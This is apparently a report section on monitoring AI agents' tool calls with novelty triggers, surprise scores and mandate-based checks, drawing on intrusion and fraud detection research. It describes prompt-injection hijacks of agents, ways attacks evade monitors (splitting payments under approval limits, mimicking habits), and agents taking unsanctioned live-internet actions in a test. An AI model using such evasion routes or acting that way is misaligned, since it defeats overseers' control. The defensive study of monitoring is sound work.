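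New tools also lead well-behaved agents to take new actions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) finds that the number of publicly available agent tools rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, so an agent that may pick its own tools has a growing list to choose from. A new job or a new model also changes the mix of actions an agent takes. In the tests reported in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, coding agents mostly ran commands and read or edited files, whereas fetching pages made up as much as 42% of one model's calls on questions that required web research.

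Calls also come in clumps, which can make the estimate wrong even when the business is stable. Suppose every new supplier leads to three calls on its first day: an upload, a payment and a confirmation. No supplier will then appear in the log exactly once, so N₁ is zero and the estimated chance of meeting a new supplier is also zero, even though one arrives every week. Counting invoices instead of calls would avoid this error.

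*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without restrictions on the distribution, no estimator of the chance of a new label is reliable for every source, even with unlimited data, so any estimate needs some assumption about the source. In practice, the company can estimate the rate from one month's log and compare it with the next month's count. If it expected 400 first-time events a day and gets 700, its agents' work has changed or the calls come in clumps, and either is worth knowing before setting an alert threshold.

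### Why almost all the alerts are false

Precision follows from three numbers: the prevalence p, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. Out of N calls, pN are bad, and the trigger flags pRN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − p)FN of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When bad calls are very rare, almost every first-time event is harmless, so the Good–Turing estimate is also an estimate of F.

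The 500 invoice agents make a million calls in ten days. Suppose one of these calls belongs to a hijack and the trigger has a recall of 80%. With p = 0.000001, R = 0.8 and F = 0.004, precision is about 0.0002, or one correct alert in 5,000. For half the alerts to be correct, F would have to fall to 0.0000008, less than one false alarm per million calls. Perfect recall would raise precision only to one in 4,000.

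Axelsson made this argument about network security software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rarely the thing it detects occurs. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two daily intrusions that affect ten records each, so p is 0.00002. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate no higher than 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct. Lowering recall from 100% to 70% matters much less, reducing precision from 66% to 58% at the stricter false-positive rate.

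People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this with security staff, but cited research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Experience since then has been fairly consistent with this argument. *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), which describes a later collection of Los Alamos logs, reports that working security tools still relied almost entirely on rules and signatures after more than two decades of research on anomaly detection. It attributes this partly to high false-positive rates and alerts that are hard to interpret.

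Axelsson's conclusion is strongest if a person has to read every alarm. An overseer can instead send first-time events to a cheap second check, such as an LLM judge, and show staff only those that still look wrong. In the ten-day example, the novelty trigger raises about 4,000 false alerts and catches 0.8 hijacks on average. If the judge clears 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the hijacks, staff see about 40 false alerts, or four a day. Overall recall falls to 72%. Precision rises from 0.02% to almost 2%, which is still low, but four alerts a day are easy to read. The 99% figure is the weakest assumption, because first-time events are by definition odd and a judge may wrongly flag a larger share of them than of routine calls.

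*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also proposes a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. It uses "waiting-time policies" to decide how to respond.

An attack may also give the trigger more than one chance to catch it. Axelsson's calculation assumes that each intrusion is a single event, which he concedes is less well founded for detectors that look for someone using a stolen identity. Metelli and Heard note in *Modelling new edge formation in a computer network through Bayesian variable selection* that a compromised computer tends to connect to many servers it has never contacted before. If a hijacked agent made three unusual calls and the trigger had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would catch at least one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the attack were a single upload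 of bank details.

### New is not the same as surprising

So far every first-time event has counted the same. But a payroll agent that pays a new account after years of paying the same sixty is much more concerning than an agent that finds another new supplier when that is its job. A surprise score captures this difference by measuring how improbable an event was, given the agent's history. A common score is −log₂ P, where P is the event's probability, so each halving of the probability adds one bit.

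| Agent | Chance that a call goes somewhere new | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier search | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| Invoices | 0.4% | 8.0 bits |
| Payroll | 0.005% | 14.3 bits |

A threshold of ten bits would flag the payroll agent's new account but ignore every new destination for the invoice agent, whether it was a supplier or a criminal's server. A score based only on how often the agent does something new is therefore too crude, and it has to take the destination into account as well.

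A patent from Los Alamos, *Using new edges for anomaly detection in computer networks*, does this for connections between computers. Researchers in this field call a connection between two machines that have never communicated before a new edge. The patent models the probability P that computer x starts a new edge to computer y as

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βₓ + γᵧ.

Here α reflects the overall rate of new edges on the network, βₓ how often x starts them and γᵧ how often y receives them. If α is −5.5 and the other terms are zero, P is 0.4%. With the same α, P rises to 12% for a source that often starts new edges (β = 2) and a destination that often receives them (γ = 1.5). It falls to 0.003% for a source that rarely starts them (β = −2) and a destination that rarely receives them (γ = −3). A public tax register that many AI agents eventually consult would have a high γ, while the payroll database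 would have a low one.

The patent also suggests choosing the alert threshold based on workload. The overseer scores past events and picks the threshold that would have raised, say, one alarm a day. This keeps the number of alerts manageable only while future events resemble past ones, and it doesn't show how many attacks will score above the threshold.

### What these models found on a real network

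Los Alamos has published login records that include a red-team exercise, a test in which security staff attack their own organisation. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy used 336.8 million of these logins from 58 days to look for the red team's computers (*Network-wide anomaly detection via the Dirichlet process*, 2016).

Their method builds a separate model for each destination. After n logins, the probability that the next comes from computer x is (αF₀(x) + nₓ)/(α + n), where nₓ is the number of earlier logins from x, F₀ is an initial guess that treats all computers alike, and α is the weight of that guess. The score for a login is the total probability of all sources no more likely than the one that appeared. For a first-time source, this is the probability that the next login would come from any new source. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy set α to the number of different sources each destination had by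 the end of the data. A new source therefore scores about 0.002% at a destination with 20 sources in a million logins, and between 2% and 3% at one with 3,000 sources in 100,000.

They then kept the lowest score for each pair of computers, corrected it for the number of logins between the two, and combined the results for each source by adding their logarithms. This last step helps with cases like one of the red team's machines, which connected to 534 different computers. That number is not remarkable for a busy machine, but many of those computers rarely received logins from new sources.

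This machine ranked 5th of 16,230 sources, and the red team's other three ranked 94th, 5,347th and 7,172nd. The method clearly found this machine, and would have found the second if someone had checked the top 94. It missed the other two, which had mixed a few hostile logins with much more ordinary traffic (19 of 10,008 and 26 of 36,253). The ranking may be better than it looks, because the top-ranked machine had received hostile logins and may itself have been compromised. However, the choice of α used information from the whole period, which an overseer watching events as they happen would have to estimate.

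Other models found much the same two machines. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) used only the first day's data to estimate how often each computer received new connections, and ranked the most conspicuous red-team machine 8th. Sanna Passino and Heard used the Pitman–Yor model. When they scored each source against the destination's own history, that machine ranked between 1st and 5th and the second machine between 74th and 151st. When they considered only how unusual the destinations were for the network as a whole, the second machine fell to between 1,536th and 2,806th. An overseer of agents should therefore probably score each pairing of agent and destination, rather than just keep a list of rarely used destinations.

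A further refinement is to predict which new connections are natural. *Model-based clustering and new edge modelling in large computer networks* (Metelli and Heard, 2016) gives automatic software updates as an example of harmless new connections. It groups users with similar connections, so a new connection can be ordinary for one group and strange for another. A later model, in *On Bayesian new edge prediction and anomaly detection in computer networks* (Metelli and Heard, 2019), combines existing network structure with the likely formation of new edges. It identified some machines known to be compromised.

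Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020), in *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, show how much harmless novelty such a model has to account for. They compared which users connected to which computers over 56 days with the connections made in roughly the next 25 days. Of the 76,240 user–computer pairs in the later period, 11,418 (15%) were new, about 450 a day. They say that flagging every new connection would produce far more alerts than anyone could act on.

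Their model describes each user and each computer by 20 numbers learned from past connections, and adds known facts such as job title and location. It gives a connection a high probability when the two sets of numbers match well or when people in that job often use that kind of machine. For the computers that users connected to, the model distinguished new connections that occurred from random ones that didn't with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a simple model based only on how many connections each side already had. For the computers that users connected from, the added facts raised the AUROC for new connections from 0.90 to 0.95, and job title was the most useful fact about users. These figures measure how well the model predicts ordinary new connections, not how well it detects attacks.

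For the invoice agent, the corresponding facts might be that it handles payments and that a new destination is on the approved supplier list. Using such facts would also help with the cold start, since a supplier with no history still has a country, a business type and perhaps a purchase order.

The evidence for agents is indirect, because the rankings come from one laboratory's network and four attacking machines, and nobody knows whether an agent's destinations follow similar patterns. Surprise scoring also loses some recall in reducing false alarms, mainly for agents that often contact new destinations. If an attacker hijacks the supplier-search agent and makes it send files to a new domain, the event scores only 4.3 bits based on that agent's own rate of new destinations. For that agent, the overseer would do better to watch something that rarely changes, such as the type of file it sends.

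## Why new, unauthorised and harmful are different properties

A surprise score measures how improbable an action was, not whether it was authorised or will cause harm. An invoice agent's first payment to a supplier the company approved yesterday may be surprising but entirely proper, and its fortieth payment to an old supplier may be for goods that never arrived.

### Eight cases from one agent

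Whether an action is new depends on how the overseer chose to describe it and which history they chose to compare it with. An action is authorised if it falls within the agent's mandate, meaning what the company assigned and permitted the agent to do. It is harmful if it damages someone, for example by paying a debt that doesn't exist or exposing a supplier's bank details.

An agent may be able to take actions that it isn't authorised to take. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can invoke with its available tools from what it is allowed to do. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports on a cyber-security exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to slip malicious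 code into a public software project. They didn't have to escape the test environment, because it already gave them more access than their task required.

Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations.

| New, and so flagged | Authorised | Harmful | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent pays a supplier that the company approved yesterday |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent pays a sham supplier that a dishonest manager approved yesterday |
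| Yes | No | No | The agent opens the payroll folder while looking for a lost invoice, and copies nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | A line hidden in an invoice makes the agent upload all suppliers' bank details to a criminal's server |
| No | Yes | No | The agent pays Northgate's weekly invoice |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent pays Northgate's weekly invoice, which matches a purchase order, for goods that never arrived |
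| No | No | No | The agent reads the staff holiday calendar every morning, which is no part of its job |
| No | No | Yes | The agent again splits an inflated bill into payments too small to need human approval |

A novelty trigger flags the first four cases and none of the last four, whatever the other two columns contain. Most of its alerts will be of the first kind, but it is meant to catch cases like the upload to the criminal's server. It comes to miss the split bill over time. With a suitable label, the first split payment would have counted as new, but if nobody objected, later ones look familiar. Checking authorisation would catch the split bill but not the payment for missing goods. To catch that payment, someone has to compare the invoice with a delivery note.

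### From "new" to "worth a look"

The trigger relies on the assumption that new actions are more often bad than familiar ones. If they are, and there isn't time to check everything, new actions should be checked before familiar ones.

The second premise can be stated exactly in terms of the trigger's recall, R, and its false-positive rate, F. Learning that an action is new multiplies the odds that it is bad by R/F, and learning that it is familiar multiplies them by (1 − R)/(1 − F). The first factor is larger exactly when bad actions are new more often than harmless ones are (R > F). With the earlier figures for 500 invoice agents (one bad call in a million, R = 0.8 and F = 0.004), about one new call in 5,000 is bad, compared with one familiar call in 5 million. A new call is about a thousand times as likely to be bad as a familiar one, but it is still almost certainly harmless.

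Security research has often blurred this difference. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) separate two assumptions behind the field. The first, Denning's 1987 hypothesis, is that attacks are anomalous. The second is that anomalous activity is malicious. Researchers admit exceptions to the second when they discuss false alarms, but Gates and Taylor argue that researchers still build their systems on it. In this report's terms, the first assumption is that R is high and the second is that precision is high, and the first can be true even when the second is badly wrong.

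*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) makes the best-known version of this objection. It examines why so few organisations used the many machine-learning detectors that researchers had proposed for network attacks. A detector can show that some activity departs from the usual pattern, but the operator still has to work out what the activity means. Sommer and Paxson called this missing step a semantic gap. The operator's judgement depends partly on local policy. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site might treat as malicious and a university as normal, even if the traffic is equally new at both sites.

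Defenders of novelty triggers can accept all of this and reply that a trigger only selects actions for a closer check, which then determines whether anything is wrong. Microsoft takes this view in its introduction to Sentinel's anomaly rules, saying that a single anomaly is not a strong sign of malicious behaviour, though several at different stages of an attack can be. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust agents' permissions while they run, likewise does not treat one anomalous observation as proof that an agent has failed.

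The reply holds as long as the operator sticks to it, which is harder than it sounds. Microsoft's own reference list of the same anomalies, for example, describes activity outside the baseline as "anomalous and therefore suspicious". The reply also depends on what follows an alert. Cancelling the payment, unlike adding a line to a log, in effect treats the action as wrong because it is new. Whoever does the closer check also needs a standard other than novelty, since the alert has already established that the action was new.

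### Two actions that look the same

More detail about behaviour will not always provide that standard. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why with what they call behavioural twins. Their problem is finding AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. They describe each running program p by a pair,

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)),

where β is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections, and ι is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if β is the same for both and ι differs. Any detector that uses only β must give both the same answer, so if one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector is wrong about one of them.

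Canale and Soulis built such pairs. One script repeatedly contacted Anthropic's model service and ran commands on the laptop. Its harmless twin did the same but contacted a public index of Python software instead of the model. They tested two rules that looked for programs that both had a secure internet connection and ran commands. Each rule wrongly flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, including all three twins and an ordinary software installation. One rule also missed three of the 12 agents, and the other missed two. A detector that took account of which service each program contacted found all 12 agents in most of its five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

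This perfect score overstates the detector's performance, because Canale and Soulis had used some of the test cases to correct it. They also acknowledge that finer features, such as the rhythm of a model's replies, might separate real agents from real scripts. But the logical point doesn't depend on the score, and it applies to any detector that omits the relevant fact.

A novelty trigger that records destinations already uses part of what Canale and Soulis call identity, so it can distinguish an upload to the company archive from one to a stranger's server. Other pairs of actions are harder to distinguish. If Northgate changes banks, the finance director may tell the invoice agent to update the supplier's account number. Someone may also use a forged email to request the same kind of change. Both account numbers are new, and both changes use the same tool on the same supplier's record. A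 longer history would not separate them, because the difference lies in who ordered the change.

Pairs like this seem to be common. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) examined all 45 malicious tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two sets of tests that use planted text to try to hijack an agent. For every task, one of the researchers could construct a situation in which a genuine user would plausibly want the same action. For example, a user might change the recipient of a regular payment because their landlord has changed banks, or send $30,000 in parts of under $10,000 to make a down payment within a daily transfer limit.

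Finding one innocent explanation for each task doesn't show that the explanations are equally likely, and most people who split a payment like that probably deserve a question. The exercise does show that an action's content can't settle whether it is authorised. Siu and colleagues propose checking four other things at every step:

- whether the source of a command has the authority to give it
- whether the agent's overall task is authorised
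- whether the action serves that task
- whether information stays within its permitted boundaries

The forged email fails the first check. The third is worthless without the second, because an action can serve a hijacker's task perfectly well.

### Writing the mandate down

The alternative to a history-based trigger is to compare each action with the agent's mandate. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, does this with an Intent Profile, a structured summary of what a particular agent is for. A language model extracts the profile from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration, which includes the agent's instructions and tools. When these sources conflict, the organisation's policies override the role description, which overrides the developer's configuration. A lower-priority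 source can fill in details but cannot permit what a higher-priority one forbids.

The profile has five parts. An invoice agent's might read as follows.

| Part | Content for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid supplier invoices correctly and on time |
| Function | Match invoices with orders, enter payments, send confirmations |
| Tools | Use the bank tool only for approved suppliers, up to a set amount |
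| Data | Read invoices and orders; send a supplier only its own records |
| Boundaries | Never change bank details on the strength of an email; refer such requests to a person |

Copty and colleagues deliberately leave the user's request out of the profile. They assume that a user may be mistaken or malicious, so they check the request against the profile too. A run preserves the agent's intent if every action is consistent with the profile, and a single inconsistent action counts as drift. Under the example profile, emailing Northgate the spreadsheet of every supplier's bank details would break the data rule even on the agent's first day, although Northgate is a familiar destination.

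Copty and colleagues tested the idea on AgentDojo's four simulated agents, which handle office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. They attacked these agents with eleven automated injection techniques, including plain commands, orders to ignore earlier instructions, fake system messages and six versions of a note marked as important. This gave 10,536 usable runs, of which 2,480 were successful attacks, 7,959 were failed attacks and 97 contained no attack. The monitors had to flag only the successful attacks. All four monitors ran on GPT-4o and received the user's request and the full record of the run. The false-positive rates below are calculated from other figures in the study.

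| Monitor | What it adds to the record of the run | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-only | Nothing | 65.3% | 70.1% | about 11% | 0.843 |
| Agent-configuration | The agent's raw instructions and settings | 68.4% | 91.4% | about 13% | 0.897 |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's request as the standard for judging actions | 95.9% | 91.2% | about 1% | 0.909 |
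| Profile-based | The Intent Profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | about 9% | 0.949 |

The profile-based monitor ranked the runs best overall. Its AUROC was 0.052 higher than that of the monitor given the agent's raw configuration, which suggests that organising the information helps, although the profile also specified which tool outputs to trust and where arguments may come from. The false-positive rates in the table come from one fixed threshold, and an overseer would normally adjust it to keep the number of alerts manageable.

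Copty and colleagues report that the profile-based monitor is particularly strong at low false-positive rates, but they show this only as a plotted curve, without giving the numbers. Based on their table, its lead over AlignmentCheck at a false-positive rate of about 1% is at most about two percentage points. AlignmentCheck catches 91.2% at that rate, and the profile-based monitor can catch no more than the 93.3% it catches at a 9% rate, because lowering a monitor's false-positive rate can't raise its recall.

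The test is also too small to measure the false-alarm rates that matter in daily use. With only 97 attack-free runs, a monitor that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3%. For 500 invoice agents, flagging even 0.4% of calls meant 400 alerts a day. None of the four monitors used the agents' histories. The study therefore supports giving a judge a clear statement of purpose, but it doesn't show whether a mandate works better than a baseline.

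A second experiment tests the difference between unauthorised and harmful more directly. Copty and colleagues had language models write 887 interactions for 35 imaginary agents, then asked a classifier to sort them into legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse and attacks. On the innocent out-of-scope requests, the classifier's F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 8% with the raw policies and configuration and 76% with the profile. A history-based trigger cannot make this distinction. It would flag both an innocent request to book the finance director's flights and an order to steal bank details, because the invoice agent had never done either.

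### What each standard misses

A baseline built from an agent's history has the advantage that nobody has to write it. A mandate is usually incomplete when a company hands over a task because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may discover that it needs another tool or file only after seeing its first results. Some systems in their survey derive restrictions from the task description or policy documents, but any mistake in the translation carries over into the rules. Owners also have expectations that they never state. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes failures in which an agent stays within its permissions but still violates its owner's expectations. If the invoice agent has always paid on the due date and one day pays everything a month early, it may break no written rule, but a baseline that recorded the timing would show the change.

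History can also show that a mandate is too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the invoice agent is allowed to delete supplier records but its log shows no deletions in a year, the company has a reason to withdraw that permission. But an agent may also use permissions it doesn't need. In tests on 544 scenarios cited in the same paper, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time, and the log of such an agent would make those tools look necessary.

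A mandate works better than a baseline during the cold start because it applies from the agent's first action. It also allows for rare but proper work, such as the annual audit, if someone has assigned it. And unlike a baseline, it doesn't accept misconduct just because the agent has made a habit of it, so the invoice agent's hundredth split payment still breaks the approval rule, as the first did.

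Judging actions against a mandate takes more work, though. Looking up a domain in a list takes almost no computation and gives the same answer every time. Deciding whether an upload serves the purpose of paying invoices usually takes a person or a language model. Copty and colleagues expect that a small, cheap model could do it once the profile exists, but they haven't tested this. They assume that the policies behind the profile are genuine, but not that they are complete or consistent.

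### Using both

The two standards complement each other because they fail on different cases. The simplest combination runs the history test on every call and the mandate test only on first-time events. About 0.4% of the invoice agents' calls are new, so the other 99.6% skip the mandate test, which takes more work to run. The mandate gives the second check a standard for judging new events, which answers much of Sommer and Paxson's objection. For example, the check passes a new supplier with an approved purchase order but not a new server that receives bank details.

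This arrangement still lets through any action that is familiar but unauthorised. The company can let fewer through by checking the baseline against the mandate. The invoice agent's 10,000 calls covered 300 destinations, so at a minute each, a person could review them all in five hours. If the mandate doesn't cover a destination, either the destination should come off the baseline or the mandate needs correcting. However, the review checks only what the labels record, so approving Northgate as a destination doesn't approve every file the agent might send there.

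An agent's history can also inform its mandate, but only with someone's approval. *Pincer* (2026) describes an authorisation system that records which files an agent opened for each request, such as the two tax documents it read to summarise a user's taxes. The system uses these records to estimate how much access similar requests need. It treats them as authorisation only if the user explicitly approved the access, because the records include everything the agent opened, and an attacker might influence the file names in them.

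*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) tests a fuller combination. The system first examines where the values in a call came from, such as the user's request or an outsider's email, and compares the pattern with earlier runs. If the pattern is ambiguous, it checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against a list compiled from harmless runs. If the call is still unclear, an LLM judge compares it with the user's request. For example, when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and the file contains an unknown account number, the first two checks can't settle the case, but the judge can match the payment to the user's request.

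On 5,380 recorded runs of seven simulated agents, the better version sent only 3.1% of decisions to the judge, blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and let 96.4% of harmless runs finish. At that rate, a company handling 1,000 genuine invoices a day, one per run, would still have about 36 blocked. The first layer learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, so these results don't show what a pure novelty trigger would contribute.

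Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their judge won't reliably stop a fake invoice that matches a real one except for the attacker's account number. The judge detects commands where ordinary content should be, and such an invoice contains none. The unknown account number makes the payment new, but that doesn't reveal the fraud, and neither does the request, because the user did ask the agent to pay the bill. A mandate would help only if it required the agent to confirm new account numbers with the supplier through a separate channel, such as a phone number already on file.

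## What fraud detection and user monitoring learned about first-time events

Phone companies, websites and corporate security teams have used account histories to detect impostors since at least the 1990s, and some have published both how many attacks they caught and how often they bothered honest users. Their results suggest what a novelty trigger can achieve, although AI agents differ from human users in ways that weaken the comparison.

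### Phone fraud and new payees

Mobile phones in the United States once broadcast their identification numbers unencrypted. Criminals picked up the numbers and programmed them into other phones, so the network billed the criminals' calls to the customers. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) calls this superimposition fraud, because the criminal's calls are added to the customer's normal ones. A hijacked AI agent that handles invoices may similarly keep paying genuine bills between uploads of stolen data.

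Fawcett and Provost could not reliably classify single calls as honest or fraudulent. Honest customers sometimes make odd calls, and a call that is normal on one account can be strange on another. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and criminals always use a stolen number in the other city. In the pooled data, a call's origin doesn't help identify fraud, but a New York account that suddenly makes calls from Los Angeles is very suspicious.

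Their system, DC-1, therefore kept a profile of each account and scored whole days instead of single calls. It first learned from 879 accounts which kinds of calls tend to appear when fraud begins, such as night calls from the Bronx. It then measured how much each customer normally made such calls over 30 days without fraud. If a customer averaged five minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a day with 15 minutes scored (15 − 5)/2 = 5. If the customer had never made such a call, the score was the number of minutes, so a brief first call added little to the total. DC-1 weighted and added eleven such scores, and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold.

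Fawcett and Provost tested DC-1 and competing detectors on sets of 5,000 account-days, 20% of them fraudulent. They put the cost of a false alarm at $5 of an analyst's time and the cost of missed fraud at 40 cents a minute.

| Detector | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls, or calls too far apart for one traveller | 82% | $17,578 |
| Best single DC-1 monitor (evening calls) | 85% | $7,940 |
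| Sudden rise in total use | 85% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built monitors combined | 88% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 91% | $5,403 |

Watching total use alone cut the cost by 62%, compared with 70% for DC-1, so a simple volume rule achieved most of the saving without using first-time events. Individual profiles still helped, since two classifiers trained on everyone's pooled calls resulted in costs of about $8,600 each, even after Fawcett and Provost adjusted their output to each account's habits. This supports giving each agent its own baseline. The accuracy figures are less informative, because fraud was far more common in the test than it would be among an agent's calls.

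Banks also treat a new payee as a reason for an extra check. EU law requires strong authentication for most electronic payments: two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone. A bank may skip this check if the payee is on the customer's list of trusted recipients, but the customer must pass it to add someone to the list. In effect, the list is a baseline that grows only with the customer's approval.

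Other measures impose a delay. Some Australian banks hold a first payment to a new account for up to 24 hours. In Singapore, a newly set-up digital token, which approves payments from a phone, does not work for at least the first 12 hours. Since October 2024, UK banks may hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, so a new payee alone is probably not enough to justify a hold. A duty to refund most victims of such fraud took effect in the same month, so the UK rule's effect on losses is hard to isolate. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area must offer a check of whether the payee's name matches the account number. This check could expose a fake invoice that gives a criminal's account number. Novelty alone could not, because the account would also be new if a supplier had changed banks.

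### Sign-ins from new places

Many websites use risk-based authentication, which means they ask for extra proof of identity when a sign-in looks unusual, even if the password is correct. *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) studied this practice at eight popular services from the outside, because the services do not disclose their procedures.

LinkedIn is an exception. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) used six months of LinkedIn sign-in history to judge sign-ins from the following six months. The sample included about 300,000 honest sign-ins, one attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and accounts that LinkedIn's security staff had confirmed as taken over. The paper compared a statistical model with a simple novelty rule, which flags any sign-in from a country that isn't in the user's history.

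| Type of sign-in | Flagged by the new-country rule | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.7% | 10% |
| Botnet attack | 99% | 95% |
| Confirmed takeovers | 6.7% | 77% |

A sign-in from a new country was 27 times as common in the botnet attack as among honest users, but less than twice as common in the confirmed takeovers. It was a weak sign of takeover partly because LinkedIn was already checking for new countries, so the confirmed takeovers were mostly by attackers who had got past that check. A company would underrate its novelty trigger in the same way if it assessed the trigger only by the incidents it had failed to stop.

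The model's advantage came from combining evidence. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 44% of all attacks using only the internet address and 47% using only the browser details. It caught 75% using both, and 89% when it also used weights learned from past takeovers.

Freeman and colleagues also distinguished degrees of novelty. In their example, a history contains nine sign-ins from nine addresses, five of them in one country and three of those five through one internet provider. One version of their method gives a new address from that provider a probability of 1/12, a new address from an unknown provider in that country 5/72, and an address from a new country 1/18. They found these differences too small and changed the method to penalise new countries more. An overseer could grade an agent's destinations similarly, so that a new folder on a supplier's usual server counts as less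 novel than a server nobody at the company has contacted.

A well-informed attacker can avoid most of this novelty. Freeman and colleagues simulated an attacker who copied the victim's browser details exactly and signed in from the victim's country. The model caught 74% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%. Without LinkedIn's reputation scores, which rate how often an address or browser has been involved in abuse, it caught only 19%. The 74% is probably optimistic, because the simulation mostly drew the attackers' addresses from those with bad reputations. On the real takeovers, removing the reputation scores reduced detection from 77% to 60%. When an attack stays close to the victim's habits, outside knowledge about the destination may help more than a longer history.

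Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (*Pump Up Password Security!*, 2022) measured the burden on honest users at a much larger scale. They took 31.3 million sign-in attempts by 3.3 million customers of the Norwegian company Telenor and replayed the legitimate ones through a version of the LinkedIn model. The table shows how often the model would have challenged a typical user with 12 past sign-ins, depending on how many simulated attackers it had to stop. These attackers knew the password and imitated the victim's likely location, device and browser.

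| Attackers stopped | Honest sign-ins per challenge |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 4 |
| 95% | 6 |
| 90% | 12 |

When set to stop 99% of these attackers, the model challenged the average daily user at every fourth sign-in, but it challenged people who signed in weekly or less often almost every time. Devices, browsers and internet addresses change between visits, so an honest user looks new after a long absence. An agent that runs once a quarter would probably have the same problem after updates to its tools.

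Telenor's security team had also confirmed 87 real takeovers. The model could catch 68 of them while challenging users with 12 past sign-ins at one in six sign-ins. To catch four more, it would have had to challenge those users more than half the time. Catching 90% or more would have meant challenging them at every sign-in, which requires no history.

Wiefling and colleagues also tested a simpler method that only looks for exact matches in the user's history. When attackers signed in from the victim's country with popular browsers, a tiny change in the method's threshold reduced the share it stopped from 96% to 53%. An exact-match rule has few possible scores, so many attacks can get the same score, and a small change in the threshold can let them all through. The statistical model gave finer control over the number of challenges.

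These challenge rates are tolerable because typing a code takes seconds. The sign-in services' false-positive rates would be unworkable for tool calls if a person had to review each alert. Challenging one in six of the invoice agent's 200 daily calls would produce about 33 alerts a day for one agent and more than 16,000 for 500 agents.

### Commands a user has never typed

An impostor who gets past a password check may still reveal themselves by what they do after signing in. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested this with the commands that about 70 people typed on Unix computers. They chose 50 users as victims and inserted stretches of the other 20 users' commands into the victims' records. Each victim's first 5,000 commands had no insertions and served as a baseline. The researchers then judged the next 10,000 in blocks of 100 without knowing where the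 impostors' commands were.

One of their six methods, called uniqueness, looks for commands that a user has never typed before. For a block of n commands, its score is

x = (1/n) Σₖ Wₖ (1 − Uₖ/U) nₖ,

where nₖ is how often command k occurs in the block, Uₖ is the number of users who have typed it before and U is the total number of users. Wₖ is 1 if the command is new to this user. If it is familiar, Wₖ is negative and larger in size for commands this user types more than others do. A command new to all 50 users therefore adds 1/n, one that 25 others have used adds half as much, and familiar commands usually lower the score.

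The alarm threshold was 0.2319. Even if the familiar commands had no effect, a block of 100 would need 24 commands that were new to everyone to set off an alarm. Requiring that many is sensible given how varied the users were. Almost half of the different commands in the baseline data were each used by only one person.

The uniqueness method falsely flagged 1.4% of harmless blocks and missed 60.6% of the impostors' blocks. The other five methods had more false alarms, from 2.7% to 6.7%, and missed between 31% and 66% of the impostors' blocks. When Schonlau and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to make the comparison fair, uniqueness was clearly the best method at false-positive rates between 1% and 5%. Impostors' blocks made up 4.74% of the data, so at the original error rates about 58% of the uniqueness method's alerts would have been correct. If only one block in a thousand were bad, less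 than 3% would be correct.

The task was deliberately hard because the impostors were ordinary users doing their own work, and a real attacker might behave more strangely. The logs also left out the commands' arguments for privacy reasons, but an agent's trace includes them, so an overseer has more information.

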